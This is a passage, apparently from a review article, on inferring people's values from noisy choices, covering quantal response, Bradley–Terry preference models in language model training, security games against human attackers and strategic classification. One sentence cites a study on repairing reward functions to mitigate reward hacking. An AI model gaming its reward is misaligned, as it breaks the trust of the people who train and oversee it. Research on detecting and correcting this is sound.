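Another approach is to assume people won't be in exact equilibrium and look for the values that make their behaviour least mistaken. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) add up how much each player could gain by changing only their own action. They average this total over the observations and choose the payoffs that make the average smallest. Since shrinking every payoff would also shrink the total, they fix the overall scale of the payoffs.

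An older method uses the slopes of payoffs instead. At an equilibrium, a small change in a player's action shouldn't raise their payoff, so the method finds the payoffs that come closest to satisfying this condition. If the data are noisy, these payoffs can be almost flat, so that no action seems to matter much.

Feik and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 simulated games in which 20 firms decided how much to sell in seven markets. Both methods predicted new equilibria almost perfectly when the data had no noise. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the firms' output, the older method's errors rose sharply, and more data made its predictions worse. The new method's errors grew much more slowly, and its predictions improved with more data.

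Tolerating noise in this way doesn't remove the bias in the booking example. Like minimising regret, it gives $8 for the 62% request rate at *x* = 0.5, the same as perfect best response. Random errors tend to average out for the firms because a firm can produce either too much or too little, but a person with two options can err in only one direction.

Feik and colleagues prove that their method is identical to the older one when a player's payoff is linear in their own action. The person's expected payoff is linear in how often they request, so the theory also implies that the newer method has no advantage here. They judge success mainly by prediction, and note that predictions can be perfect even when the inferred payoffs are wrong.

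### Noisy choice in language model training

Developers make the same assumption about noise when they train language models on people's preferences. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which is logit quantal response with two options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this model uses the logistic curve to convert the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person chooses one over the other.

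This model fails when people's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can produce that pattern. Differences between people are also a problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of pairs can't identify the different types of people in a population. For example, if half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B. Only rankings of all three answers would reveal that the middle answer is B in the first population and C in the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that a score fitted to pooled comparisons depends on how the developer sampled and combined the raters, so it isn't a neutral human preference.

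Even the amount of noise can matter in practice, although Skalse and Abate's result implies that assuming the wrong precision leaves rankings intact when data are unlimited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a method that corrects a flawed reward function using comparisons from simulated raters. Raising the raters' noise by 10% did no harm, but doubling it made the results worse. Doubling the noise meant that a rater who had been right 90% of the time on a given pair was right only 75% of the time.

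*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) drops the assumption that a logistic curve relates the difference between two answers' scores to the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Its methods train a language model without specifying the curve's shape, provided that a larger difference never makes the higher-scoring answer less likely to win. If 62% of people prefer A to B and 62% prefer B to C, the two score differences are equal under any curve that always rises. With enough comparisons among three or more answers, such relationships can determine the scores up to their scale and starting point, which is all the training needs. Kallus describes his tests on simulated data and a real language model as a proof of concept.

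This approach still assumes that the same curve applies to every comparison. In Xing's example, A narrowly beats B, but B beats C more often than A does. If A is better than B, then A's lead over C must be larger than B's, so any single rising curve would have A beat C at least as often as B does. Changing the curve's shape therefore can't account for precision that varies between comparisons.

Researchers now face the same choices when they infer the preferences of language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) replaces a single ranking with a mixture of several, and assumes that a language model makes some fraction of its choices by coin flip. If that fraction is 20%, even a vastly better option wins only 90% of the time. Under the standard model, a 90% win rate implies a modest difference in score, however large the real difference is.

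## What does it cost an AI to act on the wrong model?

A leader can lose a lot by ignoring a mistake that barely lowers the follower's payoff. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which the leader's payoff is again listed first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader plays Down | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

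The follower always gets 0.1 less from Left than from Right, so a perfect optimiser never plays Left. A leader who expects a perfect optimiser therefore plays Down, to get 1.1 instead of 0.9. But a quantal responder with a precision of 8 plays Left 31% of the time. Against that follower, Down gives the leader 0.31 × (−99) + 0.69 × 1.1, or about −30 on average, while Up gives about 32.

The leader doesn't need an accurate estimate of the precision to choose correctly here, because Up is the better choice at any precision below 69. Published estimates range from 4 to 16, which means the follower would play Left between 40% and 17% of the time. The leader would choose wrongly only if it put the precision above 69, for example by assuming that the follower never errs.

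### Strategies tested on human attackers

Wu and colleagues chose their payoffs to make a point, but experiments on security games have measured such losses with real people. In these games, a computer commits to guarding each target with some probability, and a person who sees the probabilities picks a target to attack.

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested six ways of choosing the probabilities. One was the algorithm that scheduled security at Los Angeles International Airport, which assumes a perfect attacker. Their own method, COBRA, instead assumes that attackers' beliefs are anchored towards equal probabilities and that attackers may choose any target whose value is close enough to the best. It then prepares for whichever of those choices would hurt the defender most. In the experiment, 218 participants played 2,960 games with varying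 amounts of information about the guards. COBRA earned the defender significantly more than the airport's algorithm, which in some cases did worse than simple baselines such as guarding at random.

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) then compared COBRA with strategies based on quantal response. Participants chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. They saw the rewards, the penalties and the probability of a guard at each gate. The experiment used seven sets of payoffs with ten strategies for each, and at least 80 people played each combination. Each point was worth one cent.

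The quantal response strategies earned significantly more than the perfect-attacker strategy in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and more than COBRA in five. They also beat maximin, which maximises the defender's worst possible result, in all seven.

We can work out why from the published payoffs and guard probabilities. For one of the seven sets, the table gives the defender's expected points against a perfect attacker, a quantal responder with a precision of 0.76 per point, and an attacker who picks the worst gate for the defender.

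| Strategy | Perfect attacker | Quantal responder | Worst gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a perfect attacker | 5.8 | −0.3 | −6.0 |
| COBRA | 3.3 | 1.2 | −6.0 |
| Assumes quantal response | 3.2 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| Maximin | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The first strategy makes every gate worth about 1 point to the attacker. The defender earns 5.8 only if the attacker, who has no reason to prefer any gate, picks the one that suits the defender best. This is common in strategies designed for perfect followers. Making one option clearly better for the follower reduces the leader's payoff, so the leader makes it only slightly better, and a small error can then lead the follower to choose another option.

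The quantal response strategy ranked first in the calculations and also in the experiment, where it significantly beat each of the other three on this set of payoffs.

About 10% of participants attacked a gate that COBRA had left almost unguarded because attacking it earned only 1 point. The defender lost 6 points each time such an attack succeeded. COBRA assumes no one would make such a poor choice, but with no guard at the gate the gain was certain, and some people may have preferred certainty. The defender loses the same amount whether the choice was a mistake or a preference, but an analyst inferring values would need to know which it was.

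In new games, 67% of choices were not the best response. Quantal response predicts the same gate as the most likely target, so it is wrong about individual choices just as often. But it better predicts how the remaining attacks will be distributed, which the defender needs to know to place the other guards.

### Does a robust strategy make the model unnecessary?

The success of quantal response did not last long. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced a method called MATCH that makes no attempt to predict the attacker's mistakes. It limits how much they can cost:

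defender's loss from a mistake ≤ β × attacker's loss from the same mistake

With β = 1, an attacker who loses half a point by choosing a worse gate can lower the defender's payoff by at most half a point. A very large β gives the defender the strategy that assumes a perfect attacker, and a β of 0 gives the same guarantee as maximin.

The researchers tested MATCH on 104 sets of payoffs, with 363 participants and 8,823 games. It did at least as well as the quantal response strategy on over 90% of the sets. They chose most of the sets to cover a wide range of differences between the two strategies, so this was a broader test than the earlier one with seven sets.

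Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result again by changing what the attacker is supposed to value. Their model, subjective utility quantal response, replaces the expected value of a gate with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × probability of a guard + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty

The attacker then chooses among the gates by the logit formula. Data from 33 people gave weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were compatible with people's choices, by a statistical test, in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

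Nguyen and colleagues compared strategies on 22 sets of payoffs, in experiments with 547 participants in all. The table shows the number of sets in which one strategy earned significantly more than the other.

| Attackers and game | New model better | MATCH better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 3 | 11 |
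| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They were only slightly more precise than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. The new model's strategy earned more against them than the perfect-attacker strategy did in all 22 sets, and significantly more in 19, even though its weights came from other people's data.

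A model of behaviour can therefore be worth using, but its advantage shrinks when the people or the game change. The researchers also improved MATCH by using the new score to measure the attacker's losses and the new model to choose β. The improved version was the best robust strategy, but it depended on a behavioural model. It was significantly worse than the new model's strategy in only five sets and better in three.

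### Do attackers want less or fear more?

The subjective weights predict attacks well but are hard to interpret as values. For the online workers, raising the probability of a guard by 10 percentage points lowers a gate's score by 0.985, as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. For the experts, the same increase has the effect of removing only 2.0 points.

The experts may have wanted the rewards more, been less afraid of being caught, or perceived the same displayed probability as a smaller risk. Each of these would reduce the weight on guards relative to the weight on rewards, so the choices alone can't distinguish them. Nguyen and colleagues also fix the precision at 1, so the size of the weights partly reflects how consistently people choose.

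The formula also departs from expected value in how it treats the stakes. If a gate offers a gain of 10 points or a loss of 10, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a guard lowers its expected value by 2 points. If it offers a gain of 1 point or a loss of 1, the same rise lowers it by only 0.2. The weighted sum predicts the same reaction in both cases. The formula may describe a rule of thumb that people use, but in that case it doesn't measure how much they care about the outcome.

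Such a model is good enough for deciding where to put guards. It would be a poor guide to whether smaller rewards or better-publicised patrols would deter more attacks, because that depends on the reason behind each weight. It is also unsafe to borrow a standard correction for how people perceive risk. *Prospect theory*, a leading account of choice under risk, holds that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* found that people distorted probabilities in a way that contradicted the theory.

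### People who respond to a classifier

A similar problem, called strategic classification, arises when an organisation uses an algorithm to score applicants and they try to raise their scores. The organisation first commits to a scoring rule, and applicants then decide what to change about themselves or their applications.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative who had ten hours to improve a college application. A bar chart accurately showed how much each part of the application counted in an AI system's prediction. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1.

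| Parts of the application | How much they count | Participants who found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 of 27 |
| Four | Similar | 14 of 25 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 of 24 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 of 24 |

With two unequal parts, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. On average, people spent 2.1 hours too few on the résumé. Someone who thought the résumé counted less than twice as much as the letter would have made an error of about this size, spending six hours on the résumé and four on the letter.

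Such a mistake can lose an applicant very few points. If the résumé counts for 75% of the total, the best plan adds 25 points and the six–four plan adds 23.75. Spending all ten hours on the résumé adds 24, so it is a slightly smaller mistake, yet only three people made it. This favours misperception over careless choice as an explanation, although people who like to spread their effort would also choose something like six and four. An analyst who assumed that these applicants perceived correctly and best-responded would reach a different conclusion, perhaps that they found it harder to improve a résumé.

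Such mistakes make people worse at gaming an organisation's rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that this helps the organisation when unqualified applicants fall short of the threshold, but hurts it when qualified ones do. In one of their numerical examples, an organisation that knows about the bias and adjusts its rule still does worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that an organisation can make by assuming that people are perfectly rational. Suppose 70 is a good pass mark, but a bank expects applicants to inflate their scores by 5 and raises the mark to 75. If applicants don't inflate their scores, the bank rejects good applicants with scores from 70 to 75. The researchers call this over-defence. If some applicants inflate their scores by 10, the bank accepts people whose real score is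 only 65, which is under-defence.

One classifier was trained to expect rational applicants, and another to expect applicants who fear losses, misjudge probabilities and know only roughly where they stand. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, averaged over six datasets.

| Classifier expects | Rational applicants | Biased applicants | One in five rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational applicants | 77% | 71% | 73% |
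| Biased applicants | 77% | 82% | 79% |

Allowing for bias seems to do almost no harm here when applicants are rational, although it lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points in one dataset. The gains are probably overstated, because the researchers simulated applicants with the kinds of bias that the second classifier was designed for. Real applicants may have other biases, such as the habit of spreading effort.

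### How an early error can prevent its own correction

An AI that acts on a wrong inference also changes the data it will see next. Suppose each early appointment costs the booking service $8 in staff time, and the service wants to offer early slots only if the person values them at more than that. The true value is still $10. If the service wrongly assumes a precision of 1, it infers $7.50 from visits at *x* = 0.8 and stops granting early slots, which loses $2 of value for each slot it would have granted.

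Later visits will never reveal this mistake, because when *x* is 0, the log-odds of requesting are λ(0 × *v* − 4), which doesn't depend on *v*. The person would request 12% of the time whether a slot was worth $10 or $1,000 to them. If the service had started at *x* = 0.3, it would have inferred $11.67 using the same wrong precision and kept the slots.

Errors can also persist even when the service always picks the most informative offer and so keeps receiving informative data. Wu and colleagues describe a related limit of an earlier approach, which learns from a given collection of past strategies. That approach's guarantee covers predictions for strategies like those in the collection, and the approach may never recover the follower's payoffs.

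People's memories are a further complication. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) considers followers who respond to a leader's reputation, defined as a weighted average of its present and past commitments. Its example is a sceptical voter who judges a politician by earlier promises as well as the latest one.

Suppose the booking service reviews *x* every month, and the person responds to the average of this month's *x* and last month's. The service's model of the person has the right precision but leaves out the effect of last month's *x*. The service sets *x* to 0.8 if slots seem to be worth more than $9, and to 0.3 otherwise. If it cuts *x* from 0.8 to 0.3, the person responds that month as if *x* were 0.55.

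| Month | Actual *x* | *x* the person responds to | Inferred value | Next month's *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | $18.33 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | $6.88 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | $18.33 | 0.8 |

The cycle continues indefinitely. The person's behaviour never changes, but the service's estimate of their value almost triples and then falls back, and the service chooses the wrong *x* every other month. Keeping *x* fixed for two months would break the cycle, because the person's average would then match the actual *x* and the service would infer $10.

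Hebbar and Langbort prove that a leader can learn to do well against quantal responders with memory. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy grows roughly as the square root of *BT*, where *B* is the length of the memory. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the average shortfall per round. But the leader must know the precision and the payoffs of every type of follower, and must find out each follower's type after the round. The method also takes a lot of computation.

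### What do the remedies cost?

The most direct remedy is to explore by running 200 visits at *x* = 0.3 before closing the early slots. If the service's beliefs are right, it will grant about nine slots during the test at a net loss of 50 cents each, or about $4.50 in total. If they are wrong, the test will produce an estimate near $11.67, which conflicts with the earlier $7.50. Closing the slots by mistake would cost about $141 for every 100 visits that the service would otherwise have handled at *x* = 0.8.

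Exploration is low-risk here because a bad month of bookings does little damage. A port authority would be unlikely to leave a terminal unguarded to learn how much attackers want to reach it. People who remember being tested may also distrust the service afterwards.

A second remedy is to consider several models at once. Suppose the service thinks that precisions of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally likely. From the same visits at *x* = 0.8, it would infer $15, $10, $7.50 and $6.25 respectively. The average is $9.69, so it would keep the slots. If it had left out 0.25, the average would have been $7.92 and it would have closed them. All four models fit these visits perfectly, so using several models is most useful when combined with exploration. At *x* = 0.3, only the correct precision gives $10 again.

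Robust commitment prepares for the worst case, so it doesn't need probabilities. In Wu and colleagues' game, a leader who plays Up 50.25% of the time gets almost exactly 1 whatever the follower does. The leader gives up only 0.1 for this guarantee if the follower is a perfect optimiser, but about 31 if the follower has a precision of 8, because always playing Up would then have earned 32. If the booking service prepared for the lowest of its four estimates, it would close the slots, which is the same mistake it would make through overconfidence.

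The leader gives up less by guarding against only a limited range of possibilities. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*, assume that each of the follower's payoffs lies within a known interval. The optimisation problem for finding the robust strategy is then about the same size as it would be without the uncertainty. But if the intervals were derived from a wrong model of the follower's behaviour, the true payoffs may lie outside them.

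A leader can also choose a strategy that is easier for people to learn. Karabag and colleagues study followers who have to estimate the leader's probabilities from its past actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, the leader's resulting loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*k* after *k* interactions and is smaller for less random strategies. A leader who always does the same thing loses nothing after the first interaction.

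Conitzer's game from the first section shows how much acting on the wrong model can matter. The table compares three strategies, including playing Up 49% of the time, which is nearly the best in theory. It covers a follower who knows the probabilities and one who has watched 100 past actions.

| Leader plays Up | Payoff if the follower knows this | Payoff if the follower estimates it |
|---|---|---|
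| 49% of the time | 2.49 | 1.65 |
| 40% of the time | 2.40 | 2.36 |
| Never | 2.00 | 2.00 |

After 100 observations, the follower will often estimate a 49% chance as above 50% and play Left. If the leader lowers the chance to 40%, its payoff falls by 0.09 when the follower knows the probabilities, but rises by about 0.7 when the follower has to estimate them. Karabag and colleagues found a similar benefit when people interacted with an autonomous car in a driving simulation experiment. The car did better with less random strategies, even though those strategies would have been worse if people had known its probabilities.
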